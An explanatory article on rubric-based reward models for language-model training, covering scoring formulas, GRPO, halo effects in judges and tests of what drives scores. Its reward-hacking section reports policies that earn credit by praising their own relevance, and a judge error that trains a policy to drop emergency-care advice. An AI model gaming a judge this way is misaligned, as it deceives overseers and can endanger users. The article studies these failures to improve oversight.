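# Do individual criteria or an overall impression set the score in rubric-based reward models?

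## What is a rubric-based reward model?

A rubric-based reward model scores a language model's answers against a written list of requirements, called a rubric. A training algorithm then uses the scores to change how the language model answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Each requirement in the rubric is a criterion, and most criteria have a weight, a number that sets how much the criterion counts towards the total score. A second language model, the judge, usually does the scoring by assessing how far each answer meets the rubric.

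Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays and exams consistently. For language models, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Most of the training methods described below use yes-or-no criteria.

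A judge may base the score on the individual criteria or on an overall impression of the answer, depending partly on how developers set up the scoring. Either way, an answer seems to have lost marks because it failed a particular criterion on the list.

### Why rubrics spread beyond mathematics and code

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A simple program can supply the reward for mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known solution, and for programming by running tests on the code. No such program can decide whether medical advice is safe and complete. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that creative writing and open-ended instructions pose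 the same difficulty.

The older solution is to train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. They instead assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science, each with its own rubric.

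A rubric can reward an explanation as well as a correct final answer. One of the medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the whole deficit at once carries risks. A program could search the answer for the number 150, but it could not easily tell whether the answer explains why a partial correction is safer. The rubric gives that explanation a weight of 4, compared with 5 each for the correct formula and the recommended dose. Gunjal and colleagues treat automatic checking as a special case of a rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program in place of the judge.

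Rubrics can come from people or language models. For the medical and science prompts, a language model wrote each rubric with access to a reference answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used human-written rubrics, which averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert problems in science and mathematics.

### From verdicts to a training signal

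Suppose a user describes symptoms of a possible medical emergency. The rubric has three criteria:

- A: "tells the user to seek emergency care" (weight 5)
- B: "names warning signs" (weight 3)
- C: "uses plain language" (weight 2)

The judge gives a criterion verdict on each, usually "met" or "not met". The summed score is the weighted sum of these verdicts, divided by the sum of the weights so that prompts with long and short rubrics remain comparable:

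$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. An answer that meets only B and C earns (3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5. Researchers call this method explicit aggregation.

Some rubrics also contain criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. Rezaei and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a perfect answer still scores 1 and each fault lowers the score. If the example had a fourth criterion, "advises the user to wait", with a weight of −4, an answer that met B and C but also gave this advice would score 0.1.

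A reward on its own does not yet say whether an answer is better or worse than what the policy normally produces. Most of the work described here settles this with an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy samples several answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), the judge scores all of them, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

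$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. With four answers to the emergency question, the numbers might look like this:

| Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.0 | +1.57 |
| A only | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| B and C | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| C only | 0.2 | −1.22 |

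GRPO then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. For each answer it maximizes

$$\min\left(r_i \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_i is the probability of the answer under the updated policy divided by its probability under the previous one. Clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1 removes the incentive for very large steps. The last term is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model.

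Training loses much of the rubric's detail. In the table, the answer that sends the user to emergency care and the answer that omits this advice receive the same advantage. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026) lists this as one weakness of summing, since different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. Detail is also lost within each answer because, as *CoCA* (2026) points out, standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment). A sentence that satisfied a criterion is therefore treated the same as one that satisfied none.

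### How developers arrange the scoring

In **isolated judging**, the judge receives one criterion at a time, in separate calls, and ordinary code adds up the verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source scoring framework, does this by default to keep the judge from conflating criteria. The emergency answer would need three calls. With 16 answers per prompt, that becomes 48 calls, and each added criterion requires more.

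In **joint judging**, the judge receives all the criteria in one call and returns a verdict for each, and the verdicts are then summed. The scoring prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) uses this method. For every criterion, the judge must return an identifier, a met-or-not verdict and a reason with specific evidence. The prompt also tells the judge to require "substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap", which suggests that its designers expected tone and headings to influence verdicts. The prompt's caption calls the procedure "independent" criterion grading, although the judge sees the whole list, including the points attached to each criterion. The formula for the sum is the same under isolated and joint judging, so readers can't tell which one a developer used from the formula or the word "independent".

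Some rubric judges assess each criterion in isolation, and others assess all the criteria jointly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests the same judges in both modes, with isolated judging as the primary setting, following earlier advice to judge criteria separately. Joint judging is cheaper, but it exposes the judge to rubric interference, in which the verdict on one criterion changes because other criteria are present.

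**A single overall score.** Here the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one number, with no separate verdicts. The literature calls this implicit aggregation, and Gunjal and colleagues write it as

$$R = f_\phi\left(x, \hat{y}, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, ŷ is the answer, the d_j are the criteria as text, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" in place of numerical weights, and f_φ is the judge itself. Their prompt requests a whole number from 1 to 10 and includes the instruction to "consider all rubrics holistically"; code then rescales the number to lie between 0 and 1.

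No fixed rule connects the criteria to this number. For the answer that meets only B and C, one judge might return 2, reasoning that medical advice without a referral to emergency care has failed at its main task. Another might return 8 because the answer is clear and informative. This freedom is useful because fixed weights are hard to tune, and a good doctor might well think that 0.5 is too generous for an answer that leaves out emergency care. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed sums more interpretable but sometimes brittle, and they got their strongest trained models overall with the single score. As a baseline, they also used a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

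**Reward models that write their own rubric.** Some developers train a model to write a rubric for each prompt and a judge to compare two answers in light of it. In Rubric-RM, the system that Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, built, the judge selects the more probable of two labels, one for each answer being better:

$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_{l}\; p\left(l \mid x, y_1, y_2, \hat{\mathcal{R}}(x)\right)$$

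Here y_1 and y_2 are the two answers and R̂(x) is the generated rubric. The judge reads the rubric as text, and no step adds up verdicts on the individual criteria.

Rubric-ARM, a later system by Xu and colleagues, trains the rubric writer and the judge in alternation. The rubric writer receives a reward when the judge's preference matches the human one. The judge receives the same reward, plus another for following the correct format, which requires an explanation for every criterion before the final decision. Neither reward depends on whether those explanations are accurate or the decision follows from them. To train a policy, the system compares each sampled answer with a baseline answer in both orders and averages the two results, which gives a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1.

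The method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also generates its criteria, but it scores each one separately and prefers the answer with the higher weighted sum. The difference matters to anyone reviewing a past decision because, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, one can work out a preference from two sets of criterion verdicts, but not the reverse.

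Developers can also mix methods within one rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), code checks the criteria with a definite target, such as a string of text in an image, and a judge handles those that require understanding language.

### Two meanings of "drive"

Criteria can "drive" a score in two senses. In the narrower sense, the score is calculated from them. When a reward model sums weighted verdicts on each criterion, the verdicts and weights fully determine the reward, and anyone who has them can recalculate it. A single overall score can't be recalculated this way because it isn't a sum of verdicts.

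The wider meaning concerns why the judge reached each verdict. A judge may mark criterion A as met because the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. It may also do so because the answer is fluent, confident and well organized, like answers that usually give this advice. In both cases, the score is calculated correctly from the verdicts. Judging each criterion in isolation does not rule out the second case, because the judge still reads the entire answer.

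Psychologists call this problem the halo effect when it occurs in human raters. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying how commanding officers rated their soldiers. For one set of three raters, ratings of physique correlated on average at 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations "too high and too even" to reflect the men themselves. He concluded that the officers had thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and had let that opinion influence the separate ratings. Some correlation is legitimate, since a fit soldier may also lead well, and halo refers only to the excess. Raters can be unaware of it. In a later experiment, participants who had watched a cold instructor rated his individual attributes lower, yet believed that the attributes had shaped their overall opinion of him. For language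 models, halo means that an overall impression raises or lowers the scores on separate criteria beyond what the answer warrants. The term describes a pattern in the scores and does not imply that the model has impressions in the human sense.

The judge's written explanations do not settle the matter either. Autorubric requires one with every verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that these explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations and cannot replace human review.

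*Judging the Judges* (2026) provides direct evidence that the rubric alone does not determine what a policy learns. It trained the same small model separately under five different judges. All five judges used the same rubric for any given prompt, but the resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. That spread is about as large as the gap between the trained models and the untrained one. The result shows that the judge matters, but not why. Halo could explain part of the spread, but so could differences in the judges' medical knowledge or strictness.

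### Reward hacking and oversight

A policy in training tends to produce whatever earns reward, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. One cause is a gap in the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues describe a chemistry question whose only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that mentions this and then adds irrelevant facts still receives full marks.

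They describe the gap formally by splitting the true reward into a part captured by the listed criteria and a part that depends on unlisted ones. The error in each training step has an upper limit that grows with the total weight of the unlisted criteria. This suggests that adding criteria will improve training, and their method adds them as training proceeds. But the derivation assumes that the verdicts on the listed criteria are correct, so the limit doesn't cover errors from a judge that misapplies a complete rubric.

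Rezaei and colleagues also mention a case of that second kind, which other researchers had observed. The rubric rightly rewarded relevance, but policies learned to praise themselves with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The judge often accepted these claims, so policies could get credit for relevance without giving a relevant answer.

An error of this sort in one answer's score also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. Suppose the judge wrongly credits criterion A to the answer in the earlier table that meets only B and C. Its reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and its advantage from −0.17 to +0.95. The advantage of the answer that meets only A falls from −0.17 to −0.51, although its text and verdicts are unchanged. Training now favours a polished answer that lacks the referral over a plain one that contains it.

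A developer who notices that the policy has stopped recommending emergency care will probably try to correct it through the rubric, perhaps by raising the weight of A from 5 to 10. If the verdicts are accurate, the score of an answer that meets only B and C drops from 0.5 to 0.33. If the judge has been marking A as met because the answer makes a good overall impression, the answer still scores 1.0 after the change. With a single overall score, the developer can only edit the text the judge reads and see whether the scores change. People can oversee training through a rubric only if the score depends on the stated criteria, because otherwise they cannot correct the score by changing those criteria or their weights.

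## How can one tell what drives a score?

A judge that scores by overall impression would produce criterion scores that rise and fall together, but so would an accurate judge, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. If nearly every answer that passes "tells the user to seek emergency care" also passes "uses plain language", the judge may be passing and failing whole answers, or those answers may in fact meet both criteria.

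Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how little one can learn from such correlation. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a rubric of ten criteria, and chose which criteria each answer would meet, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. A language model judged the answers, and Zhu calculated KR-20, a statistic for yes-or-no items that rises when answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A high value may mean only that the set contains both very good and very bad answers.

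### Warranted and added correlation

Research on human raters divides the correlation between criterion scores into a part that the work itself warrants and a part that the rater adds. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations*, follows work by Cooper from 1981 in calling the warranted part "true halo". It is the average correlation among the true scores, and subtracting it from the average correlation in the ratings gives the halo error:

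$$\text{halo error} = \bar{r}_{\text{observed}} - \bar{r}_{\text{true}}$$

"True halo" is a confusing name for something that involves no mistake. The literature on human raters often calls the added part "illusory halo".

The subtraction requires true scores, which are hard to get. In one laboratory method that Tallarigo describes, researchers set the scores that a worker's performance should deserve, then wrote and filmed scripts to match. Experts studied and rated the recordings, and the average of their ratings served as the true score. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) points out that expert ratings may also contain some halo.

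Another approach is to give each criterion to a different person. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012), raters scored 2,000 school essays for development of ideas, organization, voice and conventions such as spelling. Four groups each scored one trait, and a fifth group scored all four. Correlations between traits averaged about 0.54 (range 0.42 to 0.63) when different people scored each trait, and about 0.67 (range 0.55 to 0.75) when the same people scored all four. Most of the correlation was therefore present even when no rater could carry an impression from one trait's score to another.

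The remaining gap of about 0.13 is consistent with halo, but differences in strictness could explain some of it, because a strict rater lowers all four of an essay's scores. The lower figure may also include unwarranted correlation, since raters who each score a single trait may all respond to the same feature of an essay, such as its fluency. This is a greater concern in isolated judging, where the separate "raters" are usually calls to one language model.

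Later critics doubted that the subtraction measured anything useful. In the experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the true scores correlated. Only extreme differences in the true correlations reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. Several studies found observed correlations below the true ones, and Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) examined this puzzle in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*. Random scoring errors lower correlations, so a judge that makes random errors and is also swayed by impressions could appear to have no halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, concluded that the warranted and added parts remained confounded, and proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

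*Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (Balzer and Sulsky, 1992) found no agreed conceptual definition of halo. The formula treats halo as excess correlation, whereas *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) treats it as the effect of a general impression on specific ratings. A judge can rely entirely on an impression without adding any correlation, as the emergency example shows.

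### Two judges with identical scores

The emergency rubric had three criteria: emergency care (A, weight 5), warning signs (B, weight 3) and plain language (C, weight 2). Suppose judge 1 checks the answer against each criterion, while judge 2 forms an overall impression and passes or fails all three criteria based on it. Suppose also that every good answer in the test set meets all three criteria and every bad answer meets none.

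The two judges then produce the same table of scores. In both tables the criteria correlate perfectly, and so do the true scores, which makes the halo error zero. Comparing the verdicts with correct labels doesn't help either, because both judges are right every time. The difference appears only when an answer is good in one respect and bad in another, for instance after someone deletes the emergency advice from a good answer:

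| Answer | Reward from judge 1 | Reward from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad answer | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer without the emergency advice | 0.5 | 1.0 or 0 |

One test is to delete the advice that satisfies one criterion from an answer, then score the answer again. A judge that scores each criterion separately will fail that criterion and still pass the others. A judge that scores by overall impression will change nothing if the answer still makes a good impression, and will fail every criterion if the deletion spoils that impression. Unchanged scores are more dangerous in training, because the policy loses no reward by leaving the advice out.

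Even this test can be misread. A reward of 1.0 might come from a judge that checks each criterion but is too lenient about A, perhaps because it reads a list of warning signs as implicit advice to call an ambulance. A reward of 0 might be partly correct. If the deleted sentence was "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", deleting it also removed a warning sign, so B should perhaps fail too.

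### Analysing scores that already exist

The cheapest tests need no new answers or rubrics. If a judge gives an overall verdict Y as well as a score z for each criterion, a regression finds the weights b that best predict the overall verdict from the criterion scores:

$$Y_i = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j z_{ij} + e_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The subscript i stands for an answer, and e is the part of its verdict that the weighted criteria fail to predict. R², the share of variance explained, measures schematic adherence. A low value means that a weighted sum of the judge's own criterion scores doesn't reproduce its overall verdict. The judge may be using considerations that the rubric omits, but the verdicts may also just be noisy, which repeated calls would reveal. Or the judge may be following a sensible rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as failing any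 answer that lacks the emergency advice.

A high value is just as ambiguous, because regression can't establish whether the criterion scores or the overall verdict came first. If judge 2 also gave an overall verdict, its criterion scores would predict that verdict perfectly, since the same impression produced both. The regression also couldn't recover how much each criterion counts in the two-judge example. When A, B and C always agree, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit exactly as well as a weight of 1 on A and 0 on the others. For a summed score, the regression adds no information, because the criterion verdicts determine the sum by construction.

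A second kind of analysis tries to remove the warranted correlation first. The analyst fits a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the criterion and the strictness of the judge, then computes the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals on separate criteria still correlate, something other than the modelled quality is raising or lowering them together.

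Residual correlations depend heavily on the model fitted to the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this method to compare language models with trained human essay raters. The same human raters' residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to human and language-model scores together. The paper concludes that comparisons between studies with different calibrations or scoring instruments are uninterpretable.

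Such models usually represent an answer's quality as one number, which can create the appearance of a halo effect or hide a real one. Criteria A and B both concern medical safety, so a cautious author's answer may do better on both than its general quality predicts. The residuals will then correlate even though the judge has scored correctly. A real halo is hidden when every judge in the analysis favours fluent answers, because the model treats fluency as part of quality and subtracts its effect.

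Eckes and Jin tested a different model, designed to detect raters who treat easy and difficult criteria alike. In one of their two studies, the results suggested illusory halo in three of the twelve raters, but the method is less accurate when the criteria are about equally difficult. They also note that halo in people can arise from a general impression, one striking feature, or a failure to distinguish what the criteria mean. All three can leave the same pattern in the scores, but only the last would call for clearer criteria.

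### Changing the rubric while the answer stays the same

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because a fixed answer has a fixed quality. One kind changes which criteria the judge sees together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes four such changes:

- judging a criterion alone and then as part of the full list
- judging it within a smaller and then a larger set
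- changing the order of the list
- adding criteria that belong to unrelated conversations

If the verdict on A changes, the answer can't be the cause. Random variation could be, so the researchers also repeated identical evaluations with different random seeds. Each judge's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, too often for random variation to explain the observed shifts.

The four changes are useful in combination. Moving from one criterion to a full list alters the prompt's length, A's position and the content around it all at once. Reordering the list changes only the position, so it shows how much of the effect comes from the order. A changed verdict is not necessarily worse, because seeing "names warning signs" next to A may help a judge understand that A requires an instruction to get help, not just a list of symptoms.

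This kind of test also can't detect judge 2, whose impression of the answer is the same whether it is given one criterion or ten. Getting the same scores when criteria are judged separately and together rules out interference between criteria, but not a halo effect.

Reversing a criterion would distinguish judge 1 from judge 2. If A becomes "does not tell the user to seek emergency care", judge 1 reverses its verdict, while judge 2 keeps passing answers that make a good overall impression. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied this test to 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by experts. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Many verdicts stayed the same when the criterion was reversed.

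An unchanged verdict can have other causes, though. Language models may misread a negation, or the two versions may not be true opposites. An answer in ordinary prose with a few medical terms could reasonably fail both "uses plain language" and "uses technical language". A reversed verdict shows only that the judge took account of the wording, since an overall impression could still decide borderline cases. Changing a weight in a summed score is even less informative, because it usually changes only how the verdicts are added up.

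### Changing the answer while the rubric stays the same

Deleting the emergency advice belongs to a kind of test that changes one property of an answer and leaves the rest alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that it must have two halves. Some edits should leave the correct verdict unchanged, and others should alter it. With J for the judge's verdict, x for the original answer and T for an edit, they measure

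$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \ \text{for irrelevant edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \ \text{for relevant edits}$$

Neither S nor R means much without the other, because a judge can get a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0 by always returning the same verdict, or a perfect R and an S of 0 by changing its verdict after any edit.

The researchers tried this on seven judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict, so the test didn't depend on another model. When compared at similar levels of stability, the judges ignored nearly all the irrelevant edits (S = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the relevant ones (R = 0.319). A developer who tested only for stability would have thought these judges were very good.

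When a rubric has several criteria, the analyst can make edits that should each affect only one of them, and record how often each verdict changes. Deleting the emergency advice should change only the verdict on A, and rewriting the answer in medical jargon should change only the verdict on C. A judge that scores the criteria separately will change few verdicts other than the intended one. If B and C also fall when the advice is deleted, halo is one possible explanation.

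Verdicts on different criteria can also change together because the criteria overlap. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) has a language model edit an answer as little as possible so that it passes or fails chosen criteria, then counts how many verdicts on other criteria change. The paper compares rubrics written by language models with rubrics written by experts, so it treats verdicts changing together as a sign that two rubrics measure similar things. Someone looking for a halo effect could take the same changes as a sign of a biased judge.

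Criteria can also depend on one another even when their wording doesn't overlap. The survey by Chen and colleagues mentions rubrics in which one criterion is a prerequisite for another. For example, an answer can't explain why a partial dose is safer if it no longer recommends a partial dose.

A model told to remove the emergency advice may also shorten the rest of the answer or change its wording, so scores on the other criteria may fall for good reason. Deleting a sentence of similar length that no criterion mentions gives some idea of how much any deletion affects the scores. Repeating the judgments on both versions shows how much the scores vary by chance. To separate halo from overlap, people need to score the edited answer on B and C without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they find that it still names the warning signs in plain language, the judge had no good reason to lower those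 two scores.

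## Does the overall verdict follow from the criterion scores?

Some judges score each criterion and also give an overall verdict on the same answer. If the verdict follows from the criteria, the criterion scores should predict it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

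The judge in this benchmark compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. Feuer and colleagues had it compare the two on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, in one pass. Each comparison used a five-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. In the prompt, they told the judge not to mix criteria, to call a tie when in doubt, and to consider before the final verdict how much each criterion should count for the question at hand.

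The researchers then fitted the linear regression introduced earlier, which predicts the overall verdict from the criterion scores, and a polynomial version that adds squares and products of the scores:

$$Y_i = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j z_{ij} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_{jj} z_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} b_{jl} z_{ij} z_{il} + e_i$$

The squared terms allow a very bad score to count more than proportionally, and the product terms allow style to count for less when the answer is incorrect. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, and the rest of the variance is unexplained.

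| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

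The squares and products explained only two to four percentage points more than the weighted sum. All four judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the results come from a past generation of models.

The same study found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this overlap between criteria "factor collapse" and include it in a second index, psychometric validity. The index also uses Cronbach's alpha, the general form of the KR-20 statistic, to measure how consistently a judge scores each criterion across questions. Zhu objects to comparing judges by alpha because clustered errors can raise it, so the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

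### Model averages and single judgments

The two findings are hard to reconcile if both describe single judgments. If one overall impression made the criteria interchangeable, as with judge 2 in the earlier example, the criterion scores would predict the verdict almost perfectly. But for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the criterion scores explained only about a tenth of the variance in the verdict.

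The conflict disappears if the correlations compare models' average scores. Suppose that 3% of the variance in a single score depends on which model wrote the answer, equally for every criterion, and that the other 97% varies independently from question to question and criterion to criterion. Over single judgments, two criteria then correlate at only 0.03. Averaging each model's scores over 500 questions divides the independent part by 500, and the correlation rises to

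$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97/500} \approx 0.94$$

Feuer and colleagues do not say whether their correlations are between model averages or single judgments, but model averages are more likely. They write that converting scores to Elo ratings strengthens the correlations, and Elo ratings exist only for whole models. An earlier paper led by Feuer, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), analysed 12,000 single judgments by GPT-4o on the same benchmark and criteria. Its factor analysis implies correlations of about 0.81 to 0.90 among correctness, completeness and style, and between about −0.29 and 0.18 for the other seven pairs, whereas most pairs in the later paper exceed 0.93.

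Correlations between model averages are weak evidence of a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression shapes its criterion scores. One set of models ranges from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, and even an accurate judge would score the weakest model lower on most criteria. The correlations among correctness, completeness and style in GPT-4o's individual judgments are more suggestive, though good answers may simply have all three qualities.

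Arena-Hard Auto's published rankings also rely on averaging. The benchmark turns each overall verdict into a win or a loss, counts strong preferences three times as much as weak ones, and fits one rating per model, similar to a chess Elo rating. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regressions on these rankings, R² rose to 0.998 for the linear version and 1.000 for the polynomial. They conclude that the rankings look stable because the conversion hides the uncertainty in the judgments. The small number of models may also explain part of the fit. Each set contains 10 to 12 models, while the polynomial has 21 coefficients, so if they fitted it to one set at a time, it would match any ratings exactly.

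A developer who only wants to rank models may accept noise in individual verdicts. This noise is a bigger problem in training, because each faulty verdict changes the advantages in its group.

To test whether scoring all the criteria in one pass had caused the problem, Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, which the researchers took as evidence that joint scoring was not the cause. This evidence is weak, since a ranking can stay the same while many individual judgments change. The test also doesn't show whether schematic adherence would improve, because a judge that sees only one criterion gives no overall verdict on all five.

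### Explanations for the unexplained variance

Rao and Callison-Burch cite the Arena-Hard study and research on halo in human raters as reasons to judge criteria separately. The correlations between criteria may support their argument, but the low schematic adherence does not, because a strong halo would make the verdict easier to predict from the criterion scores.

Failures to extract scores could explain some of the gap, but they are too rare to explain most of it. When the software could not find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded "no preference". For DeepSeek-R1-32B, this happened to between 13% and 21% of criterion scores in the runs without reasoning, and to 8% in one run with reasoning and 40% in the other. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced no usable safety score in a third of its judgments, often because it wrote "N/A". If DeepSeek's criterion scores were missing in 21% of judgments and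 predicted the verdict perfectly in the rest, R² would still be about 0.79, provided that the judge favoured each side about equally. For GPT-4o-mini, extraction failed only 0.06% of the time, yet a quarter of the variance remained unexplained.

Another explanation is that the judges followed the prompt's instruction to change the weights from question to question. A judge might decide programming questions on correctness and requests for poems on style. A single regression over all the questions would then predict its verdicts poorly, even though each verdict followed from the criterion scores. This matters most when the criteria disagree, because if correctness and style nearly always favour the same answer, moving weight between them changes few verdicts.

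Judges can also weight criteria in surprising ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* altered every answer from one model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The rubric asked for a friendly tone, but it gave no reason to treat sarcasm as far worse than a factual error.

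Random variation is a third possible explanation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same evaluations ten times with newer judges on Arena-Hard and two other benchmarks, at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimize randomness. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variation of that size would not account for most of DeepSeek's unexplained variance, but the older judges may have been noisier. Random variation lowers schematic adherence only if it affects the verdict and the criterion scores differently. If a judge scores correctness lower on a second run and lowers its verdict accordingly, the regression fits as well as before.

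The variation in the overall verdict that the criterion scores don't explain may reflect considerations that no criterion mentions. Feuer and colleagues favour this explanation and describe low adherence as judges deviating from their own rubric, but R² alone cannot distinguish such considerations from noise or changing criterion weights.

A low value can result from graders leaving criteria blank. In their paper on Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar regression on marks that teaching assistants had given to students. On three exam questions, the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the total marks. On a fourth, they explained only 54.2%, partly because 13 students had received full marks although every criterion was recorded as "false". The graders had recognized a correct answer, awarded all nine points and not filled in the criteria.

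These ambiguities matter because a later paper uses schematic adherence as a measure of bias. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, define a judge's schematic bias as

$$S_{\mathrm{sch}} = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

They tested their method on the same four judges. It shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that the measured bias is unlikely to shift the results by more than a chosen amount. The formula gives a bias of about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and up to 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. But it counts noise and legitimate changes of weight as bias, and it doesn't detect halo at all, so Judge 2 from the earlier example would have a schematic bias of 0.

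### Newer judges

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 21 judges, including members of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The judges chose which answer was better overall in 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, they compared the same answers on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and empathy. The researchers excluded two judges whose attribute judgments depended heavily on the order of the answers, then used logistic regression to predict each remaining judge's overall choice from its own attribute judgments. The predictions matched the judges' overall choices about 82% of the time.

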